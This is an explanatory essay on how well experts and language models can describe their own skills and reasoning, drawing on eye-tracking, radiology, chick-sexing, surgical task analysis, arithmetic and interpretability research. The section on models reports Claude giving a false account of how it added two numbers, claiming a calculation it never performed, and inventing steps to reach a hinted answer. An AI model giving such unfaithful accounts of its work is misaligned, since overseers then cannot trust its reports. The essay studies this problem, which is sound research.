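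The better golfers' additional thoughts were therefore mostly not about how to move their arms. This fits the view that they do more planning and analysis, and it is also consistent with Beilock and Carr's claim that experts remember little about the stroke itself. Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing reports of strategy with reports of mechanism.

Some disagreement remains about whether experts can still consciously control the mechanics of their movements when they want to. Arsal and colleagues point to a study by Toner and Moran (2011) in which expert golfers deliberately corrected a flaw in their technique without putting any worse. In experiments where attending to technique hurt performance, the researchers had chosen what the golfers should attend to. An expert may be able to focus on one detail she has chosen herself without putting worse, even if she can't describe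 the whole stroke.

Both sides also appeal to choking, when a skilled player performs unusually badly under pressure. One explanation is that pressure makes players attend to movements they normally make automatically. *Choking Under Pressure* gives another, that worries about failing or being judged distract players from the task, which would suggest that their attention normally helps. Bermúdez, in *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, thinks both explanations are right. He cites experiments by DeCaro and colleagues in which being watched hurt performance on intuitive tasks, while high stakes hurt performance on tasks that depend on working memory. He concludes that skilled players should focus on the action they intend, such as a throw to first base, rather than on the small movements that make it up.

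Even if experts do think about strategy, they may describe it wrongly. Bermúdez gives the example of cricket batters. Coaches teach them to keep their eyes on the ball, and expert batters seem to believe that they do. Where to look is simpler than the mechanics of a stroke, and a batter can move her eyes deliberately. But eye-tracking studies found that batters look away from the ball to where they expect it to bounce, and that the most experienced batters do so soonest.

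## What experts can and cannot say about what they see and do

The cricket batters who believed they kept their eyes on the ball made an error, because they reported something that did not happen. An expert's account can also be entirely true but omit a step or a reason. Researchers can catch errors by checking the account against a record of what the person did, but to count omissions they need a list of what a complete account would contain.

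### Where people think they have looked

An eye tracker records where someone looks. People see fine detail only in a small area at the centre of their gaze, so their eyes jump to a new place two or three times a second, with a pause, called a fixation, between jumps. In *You think you know where you looked?*, Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe (2016) showed people scenes and, on a quarter of the trials, asked them to click where they had just looked. Later they asked the same people to click where somebody else would look in new scenes. With natural scenes, people located their own fixations better than chance, but no better than they guessed somebody else's. With artificial scenes, they were only slightly better at locating their own fixations than at guessing somebody else's.

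In *People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements*, Clarke, Mahon and colleagues investigated what people rely on when they say whether they looked at something. Participants looked at a photograph for three seconds and named about five objects they remembered. On half the trials, they also had to say whether they had looked directly at a particular object. They said "yes" an estimated 14% of the time when they had neither looked at the object nor named it, 33% when they had looked at it but not named it, and 63% when they had named it but not looked directly at it. Remembering an object therefore affected the answer more than looking at it did.

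This is a sensible way to guess, because people usually look at the things they remember. Someone who claimed to have looked at exactly the objects she had named would have scored almost as well as the typical participant, and better than about a quarter of all participants.

A yes-or-no question also turns gaps in memory into false statements. Someone who has forgotten looking at a bottle must either guess that she looked at it or wrongly say that she did not. Clarke and colleagues describe an experiment by Marti, Bayet and Dehaene (2015) in which people reproduced their own eye movements with mouse clicks, which separated omissions from errors. Participants left out many fixations and added many that had never happened.

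In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues had people search crowded *Where's Wally?* pictures. Afterwards, participants saw two eye-movement tracks on each picture and had to choose their own. They did no better than chance when the other track came from someone searching for the same thing. When the other person had been searching for something else, participants chose correctly 64% to 77% of the time, probably because they could work out which track suited their own search.

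Participants were no better at recognising a single eye movement replayed straight after they had made it. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They tended to claim accurate movements as their own and to attribute movements that overshot the target to someone else. But the replay showed a dot moving across a screen, which is unlike the experience of moving one's eyes, so this failure is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than a wrong answer about which object one looked at.

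People sometimes notice when their eyes move to the wrong place. In Mahon, Clarke and Hunt's *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness*, participants' eyes tended to jump to irrelevant objects that suddenly appeared, and the participants reported about a quarter of these errors. An earlier study by Belopolsky and others found that people reported nearly two thirds, but its distracting objects appeared far from the target, which probably made the errors easier to notice. Even when people cannot report where they have looked, their visual system keeps some record of it. During a long search, their eyes are slower to return to places they have already inspected.

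### How radiologists say they read an X-ray

Even radiologists, whose job is to search images, may not know how their own gaze moves. Textbooks tell them to check the parts of a chest X-ray in a fixed order so that they miss nothing. Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015) note in *Systematic viewing in radiology* that most radiologists, trainees and medical students in earlier studies said they used a fixed order, but eye-tracking studies did not find one.

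Kok's group compared nine radiologists with trainees and 11 students. They divided each X-ray into 49 squares and measured how much the order in which a person looked at the squares changed from one normal X-ray to another. A score of 0 meant the order was identical, and 1 meant every position in the sequence had to change. Radiologists averaged 0.85 and students 0.89. The radiologists were significantly more consistent, but their viewing order still varied greatly between X-rays.

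The squares do not match the anatomy, so this does not prove the radiologists' reports were wrong. A radiologist could check the windpipe, then the heart, then the lungs on every image while her eyes entered the squares in a different order each time. Her account would then describe her strategy correctly but her eye movements poorly. She might also be mistaken about how much of the image she had looked at directly. On average, the radiologists looked directly at only half of the squares, compared with 63% for the students.

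A more specific report turned out to be wrong. Kok, Niehorster and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning*, cite a 2017 study by Aizenman and others in which radiologists scrolled through the layers of three-dimensional breast images. The radiologists often reported keeping their eyes on one region while they scrolled when they had actually looked all over the image.

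Places where a radiologist looks for a long time are more likely to contain an abnormality, even when the radiologist says nothing is there. Typists similarly slowed down after mistakes they did not know they had made. Showing people this evidence does not necessarily help them, though. Medical students in the 2024 study saw where they had looked on practice X-rays, but they became no better at finding lung nodules or at judging whether their answers were right.

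### How researchers found the cue for sexing chicks

People who sort day-old chicks by sex are a popular example of experts who cannot explain their skill. Egg producers want to remove males before paying to feed them, but obvious differences such as the comb take about a month to appear. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent and looks at the "bead", a pinhead-sized bump, for about half a second, and can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide, as some expert wine tasters do. The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* quotes one sexer's remark from Horsey's paper, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

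Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, showed that much of the visual part of the skill can be put into words. Biederman had studied a published set of 18 pictures on and off for almost two decades without working out how males differed from females. The researchers then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each picture. In the circled areas, they saw that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or curved inwards in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

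So Carlson supplied the location of the cue, and the researchers worked out its shape. Some other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none of the five professionals the researchers interviewed remembered seeing simple diagrams of the difference in training. They had learned by sorting live birds and having experts check the results.

The researchers wrote a one-page sheet explaining where to find the bead and what shape to look for, and gave it to people with no experience of sexing chicks. After about a minute of reading, their accuracy on the 18 pictures rose from 60.5% to 84%. People who took the test twice without the sheet did slightly worse the second time, so practice does not explain the improvement. The five professionals averaged 72% on the same pictures.

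The novices had not become better chick sexers than the professionals. The pictures deliberately included rare and difficult types, and the professionals made no mistakes on the most common ones. The professionals were also used to live chicks, on which they could press the bead and watch its shape change. A novice would still have to learn to open the vent without injuring the chick. The professionals estimated that they had needed two or three months to reach 95% accuracy and several years to reach their best, partly because some types are rare.

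Experts could point to the right place and partly describe what they saw there, and a careful outsider turned this into a useful rule, so the popular story needs some qualification. The remark about the cockerel might still be true of unusual chicks that do not fit the rule.

### Steps that surgeons leave out

Surgeons have to explain their skills to the surgeons they train. In cognitive task analysis, an interviewer goes through a procedure with an expert in detail, asking what she does, how she does it and how she chooses between alternatives. Researchers usually interview several experts, combine their accounts into a list of steps and ask experts to check it. They can then count how many listed steps a surgeon leaves out when she explains the procedure in her own way.

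*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports how much experts left out when teaching cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it, interviewed them, and recruited three more surgeons for the task analysis, which produced a list of 46 steps. While teaching, the experts left out an average of 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

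In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) found a similar problem when surgeons described how to insert a temporary shunt in the main artery of the thigh. Those who described it from memory, without aids, left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. An omitted decision can matter more than an omitted action, because a trainee can watch the surgeon make a cut without seeing why she made it there.

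Like practised drivers, surgeons may no longer notice some of these steps, but omitting a step doesn't show that they can't describe it. In interviews about cricothyrotomy, the experts described 44% of the steps before the interviewer prompted them and 66% afterwards, so they could report many steps they had not thought to mention. When teaching, they may also have skipped things they assumed their students knew.

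Even after prompting, the experts left out about a third of the steps. They may have performed some of these without being able to describe them, and not performed others at all. The researchers could not distinguish these cases, because they compared what the surgeons said with a list built from what surgeons said. For the same reason, the comparison is poor at finding errors. If all the surgeons believed they checked the patient's neck before picking up the scalpel, but actually picked up the scalpel first, the list would include the mistake and the researchers would score it as correct. If none of them mentioned a small movement of the left hand, nobody would count it as missing.

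The figures from the cricothyrotomy study also come from only three teachers. Task analysis is slow, so most studies are small. An exception is *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, in which Militello, Salwei and colleagues adapted the method for 102 anesthesiologists who worked through simulated emergencies. Simulations also let researchers film what people do and compare it with what they say, which would reveal errors as well as omissions.

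### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty in the 1970s and 1980s when they tried to build expert systems, programs that used a specialist's knowledge to solve problems. Many of these programs consisted of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". MYCIN, developed at Stanford, used several hundred such rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. To write the rules, "knowledge engineers" interviewed experts and worked through cases with them.

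This was slow because experts rarely stated a complete set of rules. A doctor might give a rule that sounded general and add an exception only after the program applied it to a patient for whom it was obviously wrong. Developers called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, a name associated with the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum.

A rule-based program tests an expert's description more strictly than a human pupil does, because it cannot fill in gaps with common sense. A wrong answer alone does not show whether the expert left out a rule or stated a false one, so the developers had to trace the program's reasoning and discuss it with the expert. When the program gets cases right, the rules are good enough for those cases, but the expert may have reached the same answers in another way.

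One response was to have programs learn rules from examples. In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky reported that a program's rules, learned from descriptions of diseased soybean plants, diagnosed new cases better than rules they had obtained from an expert. Language models also learn skills from examples, without an expert first having to describe those skills.

### A useful lesson can be a false account

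The instructions for sexing chicks show that a description can help a novice do a task even if the expert does it differently. The novices could judge only by the bead's shape. The professionals said they looked for the bead but also matched chicks to "types", and one said there were 45 types for each sex. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that sexers need to remember particular types when the bead's shape is unclear, and that they may sometimes recognise a familiar type faster than they could judge the shape.

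They compare this with telling NATO tanks from Warsaw Pact tanks. In their set of seven drawings, every tank whose turret has a completely rounded back belongs to the Warsaw Pact, so anyone who reads that rule can sort them perfectly. An experienced observer might instead notice a grill on the back of one tank, recognise it as a Leopard, and so know that it belongs to NATO. The rule gives the same answer but doesn't describe how the observer reached it.

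There is some evidence that chick sexers do use the shape of the bead. Before the novices read the instructions, they and the professionals mostly found different pictures difficult (the correlation was 0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82. All five professionals also misjudged one female whose bead looked rounded because of the camera angle. But novices and professionals could make similar mistakes using different methods, since a misleading picture could also make a chick resemble a familiar male type. A better test would be to change only the shape of the bead in a picture and see whether the professionals changed their answers.

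Claude's description of carrying the 1 is a false account of how it adds, but it would be useful to a child learning to add. A true description of what experts do can also be useless to a beginner. Kok and colleagues found that radiologists viewed X-rays in a more consistent order than students did, then trained 75 other students in one of three ways of looking. Those who learned a fixed order did no better at diagnosis than those who learned to look at whatever caught their attention. Students who learned to cover the whole image, in any order, did worse than both groups. Experts may benefit from a consistent order because they already know what a normal chest looks like, which the students had yet to learn.

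## Models' explanations compared with their circuits

A doctor who doubted MYCIN's advice could ask how it reached a conclusion, and the program would list the rules it had applied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of language models, treats current attempts to have models explain themselves as a continuation of that work. But MYCIN's explanations were grounded by design, because the program printed the same rules it ran. A language model has no such rules to print, so researchers have to find out separately how it reached an answer.

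### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper describes the model's computation in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6.

Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes. On one route, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. On another, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The researchers call the 6-plus-9 feature a lookup table feature, because the model has in effect memorised the last digit of that sum.

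The two results together determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, so it needs no separate carrying step.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1. Claude does combine the 6 and the 9, but the trace shows it getting only the final 5, not 15. The trace shows neither a carried 1 nor a separate sum of the tens.

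The researchers also traced the answer 95 in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, and found the same features active, so Claude misdescribed the method it had just used. They report tracing only the answer, not the explanation, so Anthropic's suggestion that Claude was reproducing explanations written by people is plausible but untested. Tracing the words "carried the 1" might show whether any of the addition features contributed to them.

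### How the researchers traced the circuit

A single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes a model's raw activity hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the model's computation using features that are easier to interpret. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment.

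For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the activity of later features, and drew the results as a graph. They removed the parts that contributed little, then labelled and grouped the remaining features by hand. For addition, they could check the labels by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

Because the graph describes the imitation, the researchers tested it by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 plus 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but Claude answered 91.

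The lookup table feature also works outside arithmetic problems. Claude used it to complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Claude gave the year as 1998.

This is good evidence that Claude uses the lookup route, but the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each step, so it cannot explain how the model selects them.

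*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes experiments on a toy model whose real circuit was known. The transcoder could replace a chain of steps with parallel one-step routes and still produce the right outputs. Carrying is a chain of steps, and the graph for 36 plus 59 shows parallel routes, so this kind of error could make a true report of carrying look false.

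The suppression experiments make that less likely here, since they changed Claude's answers roughly as expected from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that Nikankin and others, who examined individual neurons instead of transcoder features, found that language models add by using rules of thumb in parallel. Claude could still do some carrying in the part of the computation that the trace misses.

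Mistakes also provide evidence of how a model adds, and this evidence does not depend on tracing. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models, mostly from 2025, to add numbers of up to 100 digits. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were carrying errors next to columns that added up to 9 or 10, the totals on either side of the threshold for a carry. Someone who carries from right to left knows each column's exact total, so 9 should be no harder than 7. A model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to judge in advance whether the columns to the right will produce a carry. A rough estimate would fail in these borderline cases. The errors therefore suggest that the model estimates, although they come from a larger model doing much longer sums.

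### What adults say about mental arithmetic

In 1996, Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues asked university students how they had solved each single-digit addition problem immediately after answering it. On roughly 30% of problems, the students said they had used a method other than memory, such as counting up or turning 9 plus 6 into 10 plus 5. Psychologists had long assumed that adults remember the answers to such sums.

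The researchers checked these reports against response times. Remembering should be fast, and counting should take longer as the numbers get bigger. The students answered faster when they said they had remembered, and their times rose more steeply with number size when they reported other methods. This supports the reports but does not show privileged access, because a student who noticed that she had been slow could infer that she must have counted, and an observer who timed her could infer the same.

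Kirk and Ashcraft (2001), in *Telling Stories*, tested whether people were reporting what the experimenter seemed to expect. Their instructions emphasised remembering answers for some adults and working them out for others, and the reports shifted to match. Response times also depended on the instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret. People may have described the same method differently, or they may have switched to the method the instructions suggested. If they switched, their reports could have been accurate, but the instructions would have changed the method they were reporting.

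Later work suggests that this depends partly on skill. Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003) found that people who were weak at arithmetic became slower and more accurate when they had to describe how they multiplied, while more fluent people hardly changed. Grabner and De Smedt (2011) recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found different patterns when people said they had remembered an answer than when they said they had worked it out. This supports the self-reports more strongly than response times alone, although harder problems can also produce different brain activity.

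Adults may be wrong even when they say they just remembered the answer to a sum as simple as 3 plus 2. Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) found that adults' response times for such sums rose steadily with the size of the numbers. They argue that adults count so quickly and automatically that they mistake counting for remembering. Other psychologists think that differences in how easily people recall particular sums can explain the times.

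### Which human report is the fair comparison

An adult who adds 36 and 59 in her head usually goes through intermediate results. She might add 30 and 50, then 6 and 9, or add 60 to 36 and take away 1. She has to hold each result in mind for a moment, so she has something to remember when someone asks how she did it. If she says she carried the 1, she is probably right.

Claude gave its answer in one word, without writing down any intermediate results, and in that respect its addition is more like an adult's answer to 6 plus 9. If asked how she knew it was 15, the adult would probably say that she just knew. That is a reasonable account of her strategy, and it makes no claim about her neurons. Claude could have said something similar, but it listed steps, two of which do not appear in the trace. Nobody could expect Claude or the adult to describe their neural circuits, but Claude did worse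 because it claimed too much.

However, the comparison rests on one sum and one way of asking about it. "How did you get that?" can sound like a request for a method that would work, just as Beilock and Carr's golfers may have thought they were supposed to give a lesson. Since instructions changed what adults reported, researchers should vary the wording for models too. They could also ask about many sums and say that "I can't identify any steps" is an acceptable answer.

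A model that writes out its working before it answers is fairly compared with an adult who works aloud. Anthropic traced Claude's computation and found that it sometimes matched the written steps. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for an intermediate step it had written, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result.

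### Skills trained without an explanation

Arithmetic is an awkward test because a model can repeat explanations found in human writing. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a 2026 study, partly avoids this problem by teaching models new skills through examples alone. The researchers trained two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to answer immediately without writing out any reasoning. They then asked the models to justify their answers and, except in chess, to state the rules of the task.

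The simplest task was to sort four to eight numbers into increasing order. A lookup task used two tables, one matching Greek letters to numbers and the other matching numbers to colours. Given two letters, the model had to look up their numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger, and give the colour for the difference. The instructions never mentioned subtraction. The tables changed every time, so the model could not memorise the answers. The lookup task is especially useful because any method that works on new tables almost certainly has to compute the difference in some form.

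The researchers also used chess puzzles and invented a game called Hot Square Capture. Each player has one piece on a 4×4 board and moves it one square at a time. A player wins by capturing the other piece from a "hot" square. The hot squares form a checkerboard pattern, and captures from other squares aren't allowed. The game has only 480 possible positions, so the researchers could compute the best moves exactly. They gave another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the rules and had it grade the explanations.

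Both models got better at all four tasks during training, but their explanations of chess and the board game did not improve to match and often included made-up rules. One such rule was that the square between the two pieces had to be hot. In general, the models could not correctly explain their answers except in the sorting task. Even there, their explanations were unreliable and sometimes described putting the numbers in alphabetical order.

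The sorting success is also weak evidence of self-knowledge, because increasing order is the obvious guess and the sorted list was in the model's context when it explained itself. The researchers found a similar problem in a version of the lookup task that used addition instead of subtraction. The trained models often stated the rule correctly, but they had guessed it about as often before training. If the researchers hadn't tested the models before training, they could have mistaken good guesses for self-reports.

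The failures have several possible causes. The chess training made the models worse at discussing chess coherently, so they may have lost the ability to explain instead of lacking the knowledge. The models also learned the skills narrowly. A model that could sort a list did noticeably worse at inserting a number into a sorted one. In the board game, 86% of positions are draws with best play. If several moves preserve the draw, a model might choose good moves without having learned the exact rule for capturing.

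Letting the models reason in writing did not solve the problem. The researchers trained both models on the board game again, rewarding good moves without constraining the written reasoning. The models learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or illegible. When asked for the rules, Llama stated false ones, while gpt-oss-20b still answered that it did not know them, which is the better answer if a model can play by rules it cannot state.

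Chick sexers also learn mainly from examples and corrections, and they can partly describe what they see. But they can talk about their work with colleagues, whereas these models had no practice in discussing the task. For a closer human comparison, researchers could teach people an unfamiliar game by correcting their moves, and ask them for the rules only at the end.

### Training models to explain their computations

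If models lack practice at describing their own processing, researchers can provide it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a model and used the results to teach models to answer questions about that model.

Some questions asked what sort of text activates a given feature. Others asked what would happen if the researchers replaced some of the model's activations. For example, they could insert activations from "Rome is the capital of" while the model processed "Paris is the capital of" and record whether it still answered "France". For the remaining questions, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and asked whether the model's answer would change without it, and to what.

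For the questions about replaced activations and hints, an explanation counted as exactly right only if it correctly stated both whether the output would change and what it would be. After training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 64% of the time on replacement questions and 83% on hint questions. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same facts about Qwen, scored 54% and 58%. Without training, Qwen scored 5% and 9% about itself.

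Models had a less clear advantage in describing their own features. Llama-3.1-8B and several other models described Llama-3.1-8B's features, and a grader model scored how closely each description matched a reference label. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 and Qwen scored 70, but the older, closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64 when it had to learn from scratch how to read the smaller model's activations, and 74 when the researchers had first trained a translation between the two. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from having similar internal representations.

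That advantage can still be useful. With less than 1% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached at least 71% of its final score on every measure, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66%. But a model that interprets its own internal representations more easily than another model does is not necessarily reporting what it is doing at the time. Li and colleagues trained each model to describe a fixed copy of itself from before the training. Since that training also changes the model, its explanations could be accurate about how it used to work but not about how it works now.

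### Access or a learned description

A trained model, like the speech-language pathology students, may have learned only the expected answers. One way to test a student would be to teach her a different way to say "r" and see whether her description changed too. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) did something similar with models in *Introspective Coupling*.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, while penalising it for changing that behaviour. Some of its answers changed anyway, so the explanations it was trained on no longer fitted them. In those cases, the model's own explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of people's stories, and 63% on decisions to refuse a request, so it was doing more than repeating the explanations from its training.

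Without the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. With the penalty, changes to internal activations that altered an answer also tended to alter the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without it. This is direct evidence that the explanations were grounded in the model's internal states, since the same states affected both the behaviour and the report.

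The training explanations did not have to come from the same model. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which were right for Qwen only 53% of the time. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model answers to nonsense questions without teaching it to explain those answers, and its explanations were correct about 90% of the time.

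Plunkett and colleagues' objection to self-prediction tests applies here too, since a model might pass by silently answering the question without the hint and comparing the two answers. Each model was also trained and tested on a single kind of cue.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines a much wider range of behaviour. The researchers had an AI agent look for odd responses in real conversations, then edit the prompts to find out which changes affected the responses. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30. The researchers used such results to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour.

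After this training, the models also improved on conversations from a different source and on questions with hints, neither of which the training had included. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) likewise reports that models can learn to describe themselves across different task formats, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them, helps this ability carry over to new situations.

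The models in the study by Karvonen and colleagues predicted the effects of edits no better than outsiders did. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well by reading only the conversation. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B also predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves when they had the same training data. They may have learned a good general theory of how such models behave. If Qwen silently reran the task, that could explain why it had an advantage with hints but not here, since a single letter is easier to work out than the contents of a long reply.

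Users would find free-form explanations more helpful than yes-or-no predictions, but the explanations improved less consistently. A larger model became better at recognising when a hint had influenced it, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen did not. On new conversations, explanations produced after training helped weak models predict what the explained model would do, but misled stronger ones because they included confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

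There is some evidence that models have self-knowledge without special training. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 2026) replaced models' explanations with ones written by unrelated models that had given the same answers. In every model family they tested, a model's own explanations helped more in predicting its behaviour than the replacements did. Seeing their own written reasoning might have helped some models, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce any, also had an advantage.

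A model can correctly answer a question about its activations without having read them. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the words of the input did just as well. Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in their stronger sense, which requires a model to represent its internal states as internal states. For example, a model that judges whether a review is favourable uses its activations but does not report on them.

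A report can also become true because the behaviour it describes changes to fit it. Belinda Li, who led the 2025 study, proposes in *Introspective Interpretability* (2026) that developers train models both to explain their behaviour accurately and to behave as their explanations describe. In arithmetic, this might mean teaching Claude to carry the 1, so that its existing explanation becomes correct.

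## Reported and measured weights in people's and models' choices

Tracing how a model does arithmetic requires special tools and access to its activations, but researchers can estimate how much each attribute influenced a set of choices from the choices alone. They can therefore give people and language models nearly the same test, comparing the attribute weights fitted to the choices with the weights the person or model states. Psychologists call the fitting step policy capturing, where a "policy" is the rule behind a person's judgements.

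### How policy capturing works

Suppose a tenant cares about size, light and quiet, and every flat has a score from 0 to 1 on each. Policy capturing usually assumes that she multiplies each score by the weight she gives that feature, adds up the results and tends to take the flat with the higher total.

Flat A scores 0.9 for size, 0.2 for light and 0.5 for quiet, while flat B scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. A is ahead by 0.5 on size but behind by 0.6 on light and 0.1 on quiet. If a person chooses A, 0.5 times their weight for size probably exceeds 0.6 times their weight for light plus 0.1 times their weight for quiet. Many sets of weights fit that one choice, but each further choice narrows the range. Because people are not perfectly consistent, researchers normally use logistic regression, in which the probability of choosing A rises smoothly as its weighted total increases relative to B's. The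 fitted weights make the person's choices most probable.

Suppose the fitted weights are 0.8 for size, 0.4 for light and 0.1 for quiet, which makes A worth 0.85 and B worth 0.70. When asked, the tenant gives her weights as 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. With those weights, A would be worth 0.84 and B 0.88, so she would have taken B. She has understated how much size matters to her and greatly overstated how much quiet does.

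The correlation between her stated and fitted weights is still 0.997. A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it hardly changes if she states all her weights as closer to the middle than they are. The average gap between the stated and fitted weights, 0.2 here, does show the mistake.

### Early evidence of poor self-insight

The tenant made the mistake that Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein described in their 1971 review of the first studies of this kind. People overestimated the weight they gave to minor factors and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. The review helped establish the view that people have poor insight into their own judgements. Nisbett and Wilson took this view further in 1977, arguing that people explain their own behaviour little better than observers could.

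Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, revised this picture by showing that people could often pick out their own fitted policy from among other people's. A tenant who knows that she chooses mostly by size may not know whether to give size a weight of 0.6 or 0.8, but she can still recognise her policy. Some of the apparent lack of insight may therefore have come from the difficulty of putting preferences into numbers. But recognition is also an easier test. If nobody else in the group cares most about size, she can find her policy by remembering only that she does.

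A doctor may also fail to recognise the policy fitted to her prescriptions because policies are hard to tell apart. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from among their colleagues'. They were no better at finding the policy they had stated themselves than the one fitted to their prescriptions, although one would expect the stated policy to be easier to recognise.

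In a second study, the researchers recorded which information 30 doctors selected while deciding whether to prescribe. The doctors' ratings of what had influenced them resembled what they had looked at, but not what had affected their decisions. They may have known what they paid attention to and assumed that it mattered. This could also explain the error that Slovic and Lichtenstein found. A doctor who always checks whether a patient smokes, but rarely changes the prescription as a result, would probably overrate how much smoking affects their decisions.

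Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that researchers try to recover a person's policy twice, once from her choices and once from her answers. If the results disagree, the cause may be the statistics or the questions rather than poor self-knowledge. For example, if a tenant simply rejects every flat on a main road, a researcher who asks her for weights forces her to misdescribe her rule.

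Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, give four requirements for a fair test of awareness. The questions should not push people towards particular answers, and they should concern information people used, come during the task or soon after it, and offer the same reminders that were present when people chose. Newell and Shanks also distinguish being unaware of a piece of information from being unaware of how one uses it. A doctor reading a mammogram may know which features she noticed and still be mistaken about how she combined them. Stated weights test only whether she knows how she combined them.

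### How well people know their own weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, designed a test that did not assume everyone chooses in the same way. Their five studies included 1,144 Americans recruited online, of whom 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options described in a table of nine attributes. In two of the studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, which varied in attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, the options were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen, which gave them a reason to choose carefully. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it.

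The researchers considered three shortcuts that a person might take instead of adding up weighted attributes: choosing on one attribute alone, counting several attributes equally and ignoring the rest, or noting which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, which gives six possible methods including the full weighted sum. Only 40% of participants used the weighted sum, though most earlier studies had assumed that everyone did. When the researchers tested their fitting procedure on simulated choosers, it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

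After making their choices, participants read a description of each shortcut and rated how well it matched what they had done. They also stated how much they had cared about each attribute. For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine stated weights and the nine fitted ones, then averaged these correlations.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
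|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation, all participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average correlation, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who named the fully correct method (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

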